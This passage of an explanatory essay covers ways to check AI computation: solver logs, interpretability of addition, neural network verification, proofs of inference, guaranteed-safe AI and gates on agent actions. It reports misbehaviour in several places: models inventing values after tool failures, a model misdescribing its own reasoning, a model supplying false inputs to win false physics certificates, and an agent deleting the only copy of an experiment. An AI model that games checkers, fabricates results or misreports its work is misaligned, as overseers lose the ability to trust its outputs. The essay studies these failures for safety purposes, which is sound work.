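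A tool can also run and return nothing useful. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested this by asking models for exact values that only a tool could supply, then having the tool return unusable data. Some models made up a value. The instructions that prevented this gave the model an alternative to answering, such as reporting that the tool had failed.

These failures are easier to fix than mistranslations because ordinary software can detect many of them. A log shows whether the solver was called, and a program can compare the number in the reply with the number the solver returned, but no comparable program can check whether an equation matches what the user meant.

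### When people can read the translation

Advocates of solvers reply that a mistranslation at least appears in a short text that anyone can read, correct and run again. In the ages puzzle, a reader can find the mistake in seconds by comparing the equation with the sentence. If a model misreads a question inside its weights, there is no such text to check. A chain of thought may show the misreading, but Jurayj and colleagues point out that written reasoning isn't always what produced the answer. With a Prolog program, an auditor knows that the program's steps produced the answer.

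The reply works well for the tax system that uses hand-translated law. Experts can review the rules once for everybody, and each new case adds only a few facts, such as a wedding date or a salary. Jurayj and colleagues mention projects that have turned the French tax code and Canadian policy proposals into programs. Most taxpayers can't read Prolog, but a form could show them the facts to confirm.

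Formal languages can be hard to understand even when the text is short. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied misconceptions about linear temporal logic, a language for conditions such as "the valve stays closed until the pressure drops". If users misunderstand a condition they have written, the tool still applies it without warning. *STL* (2023) found in human experiments that people don't readily understand specifications in a related language, and that experts overestimate how readable these specifications are.

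In Lean, a reader can skip the proof and check only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. Mickus and Petkevičius explain that once the kernel has accepted the proof, even a bizarre helper lemma can't make a faithful theorem false. For the inequality about √(ab), the reader has to check one line and some standard definitions that many experts have already reviewed.

For some theorems, the definitions alone are longer than anyone is likely to read carefully. The Xena blog describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's main library. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The AI company Axiom has proved it in Lean, and the definitions needed to state it take up about 5,600 lines. Many of them describe the sporadic groups, which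 belong to no general family. The blog's author has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully.

The author considers the existence of a proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. A proof is good evidence that the definitions don't leave out a group, since if they did, the theorem would be false and should be impossible to prove. But if a definition were too broad and let in extra groups, the theorem would still be provable and would establish less than it should.

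Testing can catch some mistakes that readers miss. Trying a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 exposes the false version of Fermat's theorem, and past tax returns with known answers can expose a badly translated rule. Comparing two independent attempts can also catch mistakes. Jurayj and colleagues had GPT-4.1 calculate each tax bill directly and also translate the case for Prolog, and accepted the answer only if the two results agreed. The system gave 47 correct answers and no wrong ones, but it refused the other 53 cases. By the rule of three, 47 correct answers are still consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%. The comparison also can't catch a misreading that affects both attempts in the same way.

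## Auditing a computation that runs inside the weights

When a model calls a solver, an auditor can see the solver's input and output and run the same program again. If the network does the computation itself, the auditor has only the question, the reply and billions of weights. This may not matter for a single answer with a certificate, since a checker can confirm the certificate whatever produced it. It does matter when an answer has no short certificate, or when someone has to approve a model before people rely on it.

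### Tracing how a model adds

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They identified features, patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as "a number ending in 9", and mapped how the features affect one another. They found that Haiku uses two paths at once. One estimates the sum as "near 92". The other finds the last digit from a memorised table, in which 6 and 9 give 5, and combining the two results gives 95.

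If the model picks the number ending in 5 that is closest to its estimate, an estimate of 92 leads to 95, but an estimate of 89 would lead to 85. To certify the method, an auditor would have to show that the estimate is always off by less than 5. For two-digit numbers, testing all 10,000 pairs is easier.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. An auditor who believed the model's explanation would expect it to handle longer numbers the same way, but the two-path method doesn't guarantee that.

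The tracing also found additions that an ordinary arithmetic test would leave out. The feature for "6 plus 9" was active when the model predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model apparently added the volume number to the year before the journal began, which ends in 9, so it expected a year ending in 5. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. They could not fully explain how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition. Their method also takes as given which earlier words the model attends to, so it does not explain that part of the computation.

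Other models seem to add in a related way. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by rotating them. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a module in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that represents each number on several circles, each for the remainder after division by a different number. For example, 17 is at 1 on the circle for 2, at 7 on the circle for 10, and at 17 on the circle for 100. The module adds on every circle in parallel. The large circles are imprecise, and the researchers think the small ones help distinguish neighbouring numbers, much as Haiku's last-digit path corrects its estimate.

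Llama uses the same module to add months. To find the month six months after August, it computes 8 + 6 = 14 and converts the result to February. The researchers could change the month the model named by changing the module's output, but they had to set the values to many times their natural size. They call their account compelling but incomplete.

Mohsenvand ran a similar analysis on his grid-based arithmetic model, which has 24 layers. He applied the model's final output step to the intermediate numbers after each layer to see which token the model would write if it stopped there. The correct token typically became the top choice and remained so after layer 19 for additions and layer 20 for multiplications. Up to layer 15, it was the top choice in at most 13% of cases.

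He then tried to change the answers. To turn a 12 into a 15, he took the average internal state for views whose answer is 15, subtracted the average for views whose answer is 12, and added the difference to the current state. When applied after layer 20, this produced the chosen wrong answer in 79 of 80 addition steps and all 80 multiplication steps. It never worked at layer 15 or earlier, and for multiplication it still failed on every step at layer 19.

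This is good evidence about where the network determines a digit, but it doesn't show that the digit is right. Mohsenvand's guarantee comes from testing all 2,446 views, and it would hold even if nobody knew which layer mattered. An explanation of the mechanism is most useful for inputs that nobody can test, and for those inputs it needs to be complete. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends findings about a single input, such as which words receive the most attention, to guarantees for small variations of that input, which is still much less than a guarantee for every sum.

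### Proving a property for every input

Another approach is to treat the network as a mathematical function and prove something about all its outputs. An auditor might want to prove that the network outputs the correct sum for every pair of six-digit numbers. Verification programs usually search for a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves the property.

The search is hard because each ReLU unit has two modes, passing its input on or outputting 0. Once someone fixes the mode of every unit, the network becomes linear equations and inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes, or about 10⁹⁰.

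Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that was fast for every network would also be fast for every SAT problem, and nobody knows such a method. The proof turns SAT formulas into networks. Suppose x, y and z are each 0 or 1, and a unit computes

1 − relu(1 − x − y − z)

The unit outputs 0 if x, y and z are all 0, and 1 otherwise, so it computes "x or y or z". The network represents "not x" as 1 − x. It computes one such output for each clause and adds them up. The total equals the number of clauses only if the inputs satisfy the whole formula, so proving that the total always stays below that number means proving that the formula has no solution. The full construction includes extra units to ensure that every input is 0 or 1.

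This result is about the worst case, and many networks are easier. Reluplex is an SMT solver with special rules for relu. Katz and colleagues used it on networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 relu units, about ten times the size earlier methods could handle. So an auditor who wants a proof about a network may still need an external solver.

#### Bounds instead of cases

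For larger networks, verifiers often calculate a range that must contain each output. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One unit computes x₁ + x₂ and another computes x₁ − x₂. The output is their sum, 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. But a verifier that keeps only the range of each unit gets −2 to 2 for both, and adding those ranges gives −4 to 4 for the output.

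The wider range is correct but less useful. If the auditor needs to show that the output stays below 3, this method returns "unknown" even though the property holds. The slack can grow from layer to layer. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used such ranges for the inner layers of a six-layer network, some final bounds were more than 700 units looser than those of a more careful method. Complete verifiers respond to an "unknown" by splitting the problem into cases and calculating new bounds for each, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

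The same researchers obtained a complete proof for a large image-recognition network from the field's annual competition. In a memory test, they also calculated bounds for a network with about a billion weights but only one hidden layer. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of benchmark problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

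Researchers most often study robustness, meaning that a small change to an image should not change its label. This is the wrong property for a calculator, because changing one digit of a sum should change the answer. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) states that verification of language models still relies mainly on probing and testing. Proofs about trained transformers exist, but for very small ones. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) describes an algorithm that can prove that, after a certain text, no user addition within a given length will change the model's output. The paper tests the algorithm on a single-layer transformer.

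The number of weights matters less when there are few possible inputs. A laptop can check all 2,446 views of Mohsenvand's model in three and a half minutes.

### Compact proofs: using an explanation to shorten a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, combine the two approaches by working out how a network functions and using the explanation to avoid testing every input. They trained 151 transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no feed-forward part. The transformers were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

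The attention head gives larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to. For the input 12, 40, 7, 39, the number 40 gets about 77% of the attention, 39 gets nearly all the rest, and the model outputs 40. The order of the numbers has almost no effect.

The longest proof tests all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, which a computer can do. A shorter one uses the fact that order hardly matters. It considers only inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last, and one other), then allows for the worst effect that order could have. Even shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation, such as the steady rise in attention from one number to the next.

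| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tests every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Considers inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Uses more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantees get weaker because the explanation is not quite complete. The weights also contain small irregularities that look like noise, and a proof has to cover the case where these combine in the most harmful way, even though in practice they mostly don't. With a cruder estimate of the noise, some of the short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this as a strength of the method, because a proof's length and the tightness of its bound measure how good an explanation is.

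The results are discouraging for auditing exact computation. Even the proof that tests every input shows only that an average model fails on about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. The second proof would not rule out nearly 800,000 failures. These transformers have one layer, so noise has many more chances to build up in a chat model, which has dozens.

Later researchers have extended compact proofs to transformers that do modular addition (addition on a clock face) and related operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing each proof by hand as the main obstacle to extending the method to larger models. It proposes starting from a crosscoder, a second network that extracts features shared by several layers, but the formal proof has not yet been written.

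### Proofs that a particular model ran

A customer who pays for access to a model can't see whether the company ran the advertised model or a cheaper one. Cryptographic proofs of inference let the customer check. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for models with public weights. A registry publishes a short digest that fixes the weights. With each reply, the server supplies a proof that these weights, the customer's prompt and an agreed random seed produce exactly that text, including where it stops.

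The server turns the intermediate numbers of the computation into polynomials, and the model's rules become equations between them. Instead of running the model again, the checker tests these equations at random points that the server can't choose. If the server breaks a rule, the two sides of some equation are different polynomials, which agree at only a tiny share of points. Solberg puts the chance that a false proof passes at about 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

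For a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B, one graphics processor produces the proof in 92.5 seconds, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, depending on request length. The proof is about 135 megabytes, and one ordinary processor core checks it in 19 seconds.

Solberg replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because rounding in ordinary model arithmetic can vary from run to run. In a test on encyclopaedia text, the new version's top-ranked next token differs from the original's at 13.7% of positions, but its scores on question-answering tests are only slightly lower.

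On a set of 1,319 school word problems, the whole-number version answered 88.0% correctly. It could also supply a valid proof for each of its wrong answers, about 158 in total. If a model wrongly writes 127 × 82 = 10,314, the proof establishes that this model wrote 10,314. Auditors need that proof when they suspect a company has switched models, but it does not show whether the product is correct.

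A proof of inference can support correctness if someone has separately proved the network exact. A remote customer could then learn from the proof of inference that the certified weights ran, and conclude that the answer is right. Both proofs would have to cover the same arithmetic, so Mohsenvand, for example, would have to repeat his full check on a whole-number version of his model.

Solberg's proofs also leak information about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal every weight. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, keeps the weights secret and works on a model with 400 billion of them. According to *Maverick* (2026), FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt, and checking the proof takes about 21 seconds. *Maverick* presents a method that needs less computation, in which the customer's computer checks the server's work as it arrives. In *FlashProve-Next*,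 Song (2026) aims to prove replies from ordinary floating-point servers, which would avoid changing the model. All of these systems establish which computation ran. Better engineering will reduce the computation they need, but it will not make them check whether the answer is correct.

### What written reasoning shows

A chain of thought is much easier to read than weights. If a model writes out a long addition column by column, a reader or a short program can check each line. Correct steps that lead to the answer show that the answer is right, even if the model found it in some other way. Haiku's account of 36 + 59 is a valid proof that the sum is 95, although it misdescribes how the network computed it.

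An auditor can use a model's written steps to predict its next answer only if the model relies on those steps and they are complete. Researchers have repeatedly found that the written reasoning of language models can omit things that influenced the answer, or give reasons that played no part in it. Each token also comes from a full pass through the network, so a model that writes "the total is 1,399" may have done the whole addition without writing any of it down.

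Percepta's interpreter is designed so that it has to use what it writes, so its trace contains every step of the program. An auditor can run the same program in an ordinary WebAssembly interpreter and compare the two traces line by line, but the ordinary interpreter could also have supplied the answer.

### What a solver's log contains

For the tour of Austria's provincial capitals, a good log would contain the distance table, each constraint the model wrote, the solver's name, version and settings, and the result of 1564 km with the verdict "optimal". Anyone can load the same file into the same version and run it again, or remove a constraint to see whether the route changes. Whoever keeps the log could falsify it, but a second run would normally expose that.

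When a run is repeated, a solver that uses several processor cores may return a different tour of the same length, and one with a time limit may stop earlier on a slower machine. The log should therefore record the random seed, and the solver should, where possible, have a limit on search steps instead of seconds. For a large search, people rely on the certificate, if there is one, and on the program being the same each time.

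A company can also log a language model's prompt, version and reply, but running the same prompt again may give a different text. Solberg points out that one changed token alters everything after it. Mohsenvand's system produces the records closest to a solver's log. Its certificate lists the device, the software version and digests of the model files. When the system solves an algebra problem, each line of the solution also records the grid calculations that produced its numbers. Conventional software outside the network keeps these records.

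| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing of features | Roughly how the network reached certain answers | Untested inputs and unexplained parts of the network |
| Proof about the network | A stated property for every input in a set | Properties too hard to prove or to write down |
| Proof of inference | That a particular model produced the reply | Whether the reply is right |
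| Written reasoning | That the answer is right, if the steps are | Whether the model used those steps |
| Solver's log | The exact problem, program and result | Why the model posed that problem, and what it did with the result |

The gap in the last row is serious. Suppose a log shows that a model multiplied a salary by 0.22. The log does not show why the model chose that tax rate, whether it considered another, or whether it later ignored the result. To learn why a model posed a particular problem, an auditor still has to study the network or its written reasoning, with all the difficulties described above. Using a solver only removes the need to study the calculation itself in this way.

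### Circuits compiled from a known program

Defenders of absorbed computation can reply that most of these difficulties come from training. If a programmer compiles a known algorithm into weights, nobody has to discover the algorithm afterwards. An auditor could read the source program, recompile it, and compare the resulting weights with the model's.

The evidence for this reply is fairly strong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write networks for 30 new specifications, such as made-up checksum rules and calendars, and proved 25 of them exact at the first attempt. The other five, all for tax schedules, stayed within 11 cents of the right amount. Most of the proofs for their earlier networks took seconds, because the weights are small whole numbers or short fractions. Verifying neural networks is NP-complete in general, but the proofs can use the simple structure of these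 networks.

The reply also partly holds inside a chat model. Sah's circuit for Granite has just over a million nonzero weights in a model of about three billion, and an auditor knows where all of them are. The circuit never switched on in 11,134 tests with text outside its range.

The rest of the chat model, however, is still a trained network. It generates the text before the sum and controls what happens after the circuit has finished, so it could turn a correct 1399 into 13990. Reading the circuit's source would not reveal that fault. Reading an external calculator's source would not reveal it either, but ordinary software can insert the calculator's result into the reply.

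Further training can also make the weights differ from their source. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers, worked out its algorithm, and copied its weights into a larger model. They then trained the larger model on a mixture of 80% subtraction and 20% addition. It learned to do both accurately and reused the copied circuits for both. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build on a circuit they understand, but training can change the copied weights, so an auditor would have to analyse them again. If developers freeze the circuit's weights, the auditor can instead confirm with a simple file comparison that they have not changed.

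## What external verification contributes to AI safety

A proof that a calculation is right doesn't show that acting on the result is safe. Some AI safety researchers want to extend external checking from calculations to actions. A powerful AI system would be allowed to act only after a separate program had confirmed a proof that the action met a stated safety requirement. The AI could find the action and the proof by any method, because people would have to trust only the checker, the requirement and the description of the world used in the proof.

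### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, divide such proposals into three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides a proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

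Suppose an AI drives a car at 20 metres per second, and the specification forbids it to hit a stationary obstacle that its sensors detect 50 metres ahead. According to the world model, the brakes engage within half a second and then slow the car by at least 6 metres per second every second. The car travels at most 10 metres before braking and 20² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 33 metres while braking. It stops within about 43 metres, so the verifier accepts the safety proof. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, and it would need 110 metres to stop. The car could then hit the obstacle even though the proof is valid, because the proof relies on the braking rate in the world model.

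For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues want self-driving cars to have monitors that check the model's assumptions during the journey and hand control to a backup system if any of those assumptions fails. In this example, a backup that had already slowed the car to 13 metres per second could stop it within 49 metres even on ice.

The world model, the specification and the verifier can each be weak or strong. A world model might be a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, a causal model that experts have audited, or a model proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete statement of everything people might want. Verifiers range from improvised tests to short, readable proofs, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect strong guarantees only from the top of that range.

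*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes a more sweeping proposal, in which programs would carry proofs of their own safety, and computer chips, drones and DNA synthesis machines would not run any program without one. A terrorist trying to make a virus would be blocked at every stage, from the design software to the drones. AI systems could write the programs and the proofs but not the proof checker.

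Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of these programs to be ordinary code, because trained networks are too messy to verify. Networks would help discover algorithms, and people or other AI systems would then extract them. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case in which an automated method worked out how a network adds numbers and rewrote the procedure in Python. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly. This is the reverse of absorbed computation, because the network finds the procedure and a conventional program runs it.

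They also argue that proof is the only path to safety. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, some sequence of events must violate that property. A capable adversary may find that sequence. The logic is sound, but it concerns proofs that exist in principle. The shortest proof of a true property may be far too long for anyone to find or check, so the lack of a known proof doesn't show that a system is unsafe.

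### ARIA's programme changes direction

The Safeguarded AI programme is probably the largest attempt these proposals have inspired to build such a system. It is run by ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and has £59 million in funding. It began in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this demonstration would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

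ARIA has since dropped two parts of that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled a strand of specialised machine-learning research because ordinary frontier models would probably acquire the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million went to software tools instead. ARIA later cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications, although the existing projects continued.

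At ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple, who is now an adviser. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is building an open-source toolkit that lets large numbers of AI agents write formal models and proofs, and its first application is cybersecurity. The programme's web page announces eight cybersecurity projects with total funding of £22 million. Their targets include software for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

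Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because verified software has a track record there. HACMS, an earlier American defence programme, put verified components into real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and they withstood sustained attacks by testers. Verifying software used to take enormous effort, but AI can now write many of the proofs. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids and water systems. He argued that a proof kernel would be much harder for a model to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. That still seems right, although the kernel bugs of 2026 show that cheating is possible.

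The change of direction also narrows what the programme can show about AI safety. A verified firewall would protect people against many attacks, including those by AI systems, but it wouldn't show that anyone can write a specification for a general-purpose AI or persuade its developer to use a gatekeeper.

### Checking one action by an agent

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) presents a smaller design that applies the idea to existing AI agents. It distinguishes semantic from computational verification. Semantic verification, which Koomullil doesn't attempt, would establish a truth about the world, such as "this diagnosis is correct". Computational verification establishes that an output meets a stated formal condition, given certain inputs. For example, a certificate might show that sources support exactly 82.3% of an answer's claims by weight. Another model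 has judged which claims the sources support, and if its judgements are wrong, the percentage is worthless even though it was calculated correctly.

Koomullil uses preconditions, which must hold before an agent acts, and postconditions, which must hold afterwards. In an invented example, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of notes by deleting drafts more than 30 days old, and the agent proposes to delete `notes/old_meeting.md`.

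1. The software checks the precondition: the file exists, is more than 30 days old, belongs to the user, and lies inside the permitted folder. The file is 52 days old and meets the other three conditions too.
2. A separate program deletes the file. The language model never touches the disk itself.
3. The software checks the postcondition: the file has gone and everything else is as it was.

The agent then proposes to delete `notes/shared/team_design.md`. This file belongs to the team, so the precondition fails and the software blocks the deletion. In the full example, the software carries out seven of nine deletions and reports the other two.

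Most of the protection comes from the precondition. If the deletion program had a bug and removed a second file, checking the postcondition would reveal the loss but wouldn't restore the file. The conditions also can't express whether the user still needs the notes from that meeting. The agent that Rahman and colleagues studied deleted the only copy of an experiment, and a rule about age and ownership might well have allowed that.

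Koomullil tested the design with 18 unsafe actions in a small file system. GPT-5 ran the agent but almost always refused malicious instructions, so Koomullil inserted the unsafe actions directly, which means the test measures the gate and not the model's judgement. The gate blocked 12 of the 18, missing its 95% target, while a simple list of forbidden patterns blocked 5. The gate blocked none of six harmless deletions and similar actions, but six are too few to show that false alarms are rare.

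The six failures are more informative than the success rate. Five were deletions that stayed within the five-file limit, and the sixth moved a recent file under a rule that didn't mention file age. All six obeyed the rules as written, and the Lean theorem behind the gate, which holds without added axioms, remained true. Koomullil points out that such a theorem guarantees that the stated property is checked correctly, not that it is the right one. The log showed which rules to extend, but only after somebody had recognised the six actions as unsafe.

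### Letting only a physics engine certify

*Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, 2026) presents a system called Physics-Anchored Certification. A language model proposes a design, and a conventional program, the engine, tests it against published equations. Only the engine can certify a design. If the design fails, the engine reports which law it breaks and by how much, and the model tries again. The paper covers five fields, including drone rotors, electrical filters and drug particles.

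Their main finding is that adding a checker isn't enough if the model controls what the checker sees. One task concerns two orbiting bodies with masses of 36 and 29 times the Sun's. The user asks the system to confirm that their chirp mass, a quantity that governs the gravitational waves they emit, is 50. The formula is

(m₁ × m₂)^(3/5) / (m₁ + m₂)^(1/5)

which gives 28.1, so the system should refuse. But suppose the checker accepts masses from the model. The model can submit two masses of 57.4, for which the formula does give 50, and the checker will correctly certify the wrong pair of bodies. Under this arrangement, the model obtained false certificates in 19 of 45 trials on three tasks of this kind.

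Vyas and Stoev's remedy is to set the masses in the task as inputs that the model can't change. The engine calculates the chirp mass from them, so the model can't supply the result either. In 80 adversarial trials, this version issued no false certificates.

The 80 trials weren't a random sample of the tasks the system will face, so the rule of three can't be used to cap the true failure rate at about 3.8%. Fifty came from running two models on the same 25 impossible tasks, and the other 30 repeated three astrophysics tasks under difficult conditions, including a bug that the researchers had put in the engine. Vyas and Stoev therefore treat the trials as a check on the implementation and don't estimate a failure rate. The design itself is better evidence, because it removes the step where the substitution happened. That argument covers only this method of cheating, not other bugs in the engine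 or mistakes in entering the task.

The three possible verdicts also deserve different amounts of trust. "Certified" means that the engine has calculated that the design satisfies its equations, and "unknown" leaves the question open. But the system returns "impossible" after several different attempts fail for the same reason, which isn't a proof like those SAT solvers produce. In one case it declared an achievable task impossible. Even a certified design can fail in a laboratory if the equations leave out a force that matters.

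The engine made the system more useful. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, produced valid designs for 26 of 50 achievable tasks on its own and for 44 with the engine. For electrical filters and chirp masses, a plain solver with no language model handled all 14 cases the researchers tried. In those two fields, the solver could do all the exact work, and the model only had to understand requests in English.

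### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that guarantees about the physical world are out of reach in the near term for the most important threats. For example, proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of its effects on the human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex. *Formal Verification is Overrated* likewise suggests that such a proof would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

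Defenders reply that many useful guarantees are much narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. The guarantee doesn't require simulating a body, because a program only has to compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. A dangerous sequence missing from the list would still pass, so the broader guarantee is lost.

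A proof also doesn't always need a detailed prediction. Engineers can show that a swinging pendulum never rises above its starting height without calculating its position at every moment. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar approach for people, in which the model allows a range of behaviour and the verifier must show that the system is safe for all of it. A car's world model could allow a pedestrian to walk in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. But a pedestrian standing 1.5 metres from the car's path could then step into it within half a second, and the car in the earlier example needs over 40 metres to stop. Such a cautious model makes the proof possible, but it makes the car much less useful, because the car would have to crawl past everyone on the pavement.

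Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that every model is partly wrong by arguing that a guarantee can include the uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a valid proof stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The risk compounds just as a language model's errors do over a long task, so a 99.9% chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps requires an ε of about one in a million. Someone still has to justify the value of ε, and a figure that low would be hard to defend for human behaviour.

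They also argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because an AI that can carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a safety proof has to cover every plan the specification forbids, not just the one working plan an attacker needs. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in its weights in a form that nobody can put into a proof.

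*On Controllability of AI* (2020) includes another objection, by Ben Goertzel, that a proof relying on current physics may lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues would also require the system to stay within conditions where current theories are known to be accurate. This seems a good answer for most machines on Earth, and missing knowledge of biology and people is a much bigger problem than unknown physics.

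#### Proofs about a part

Dickson uses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, to illustrate a proof that covers only one component of a system. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the rover's onboard software was free of certain internal faults. The proof didn't cover the parachute, the weather or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the chance of failure from 50% to roughly 40%.

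A user must also know that the proof applies to the machine they are using. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys, so that an altered machine can no longer pass as a certified one. Dickson expects that users would still need continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. Cryptographic proofs of inference, such as Solberg's, answer part of this objection because a remote customer can use them to check which weights ran, though not what a drone or a synthesiser did with the output.

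Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would help with proving theorems but doubted that it would soon help with modelling the world. The prediction about theorems has held up very well, as recent proofs of open problems and of working software show. ARIA's retreat from physical applications is consistent with the doubt about modelling, although the agency attributed this retreat to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence.

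### Which safety properties people can state exactly

A checker needs a formal requirement, and some requirements lose much more than others in translation.

| What people want | A formal version | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct total | The output equals the sum of the inputs | Someone enters the wrong figures |
| A secure computer | Nobody can log in without valid credentials | A thief has a valid password |
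| A careful agent | Every deletion meets the conditions on age, owner and folder | The file was the only copy |
| A safe DNA synthesiser | No order matches a listed pathogen | A dangerous sequence is missing from the list |
| Advice that harms nobody | Theoretical definitions of harm and causation | People disagree about harm, and the effects depend on the reader |
| A model with no intention to deceive | No established version for trained networks | Nobody can reliably read a network's beliefs and aims |

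Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty in the last two rows. A developer can replace "harm" with something easier to measure, such as the number of complaints, but a capable system may then find ways to reduce complaints without reducing harm. They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also have to formalise what the system should do, and that AI can help by finding cases where two candidate specifications disagree. This is a fair defence against rival approaches, but the specification remains the weakest part. Ammann similarly concludes that as AI takes over writing proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine closely.

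The chance of harm from a verified system therefore has three parts:

P(harm) ≤ P(violation within the model) + P(world departs from the model) + P(harm despite meeting the specification)

A valid proof reduces the first term to zero if the checker works. Exact computation, whether inside or outside the network, does not change the other two. In cybersecurity, the first term is often large because attackers exploit ordinary programming errors, so proofs can prevent a great deal of harm. For a chatbot that gives medical or political advice, nearly all the risk is in the last term.

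Checking each action separately can also miss a harmful sequence. Suppose a company lets an agent pay approved suppliers up to £1,000 at a time. A fraudster gets a false supplier onto the list, and the agent makes 50 payments of £900. Every sum is correct and every payment obeys the rule. A daily limit of £5,000 would reduce the loss, but someone has to think of adding it beforehand.

A limit of that kind works without anyone knowing the model's intentions, which is a major advantage over trying to verify them. If the payment software enforces the daily limit, an agent that is honest, mistaken or trying to steal can't exceed the limit through that software. The guarantee covers only payments made through the software, so the company still has to find out by other means whether the agent is persuading an employee to make transfers by hand.
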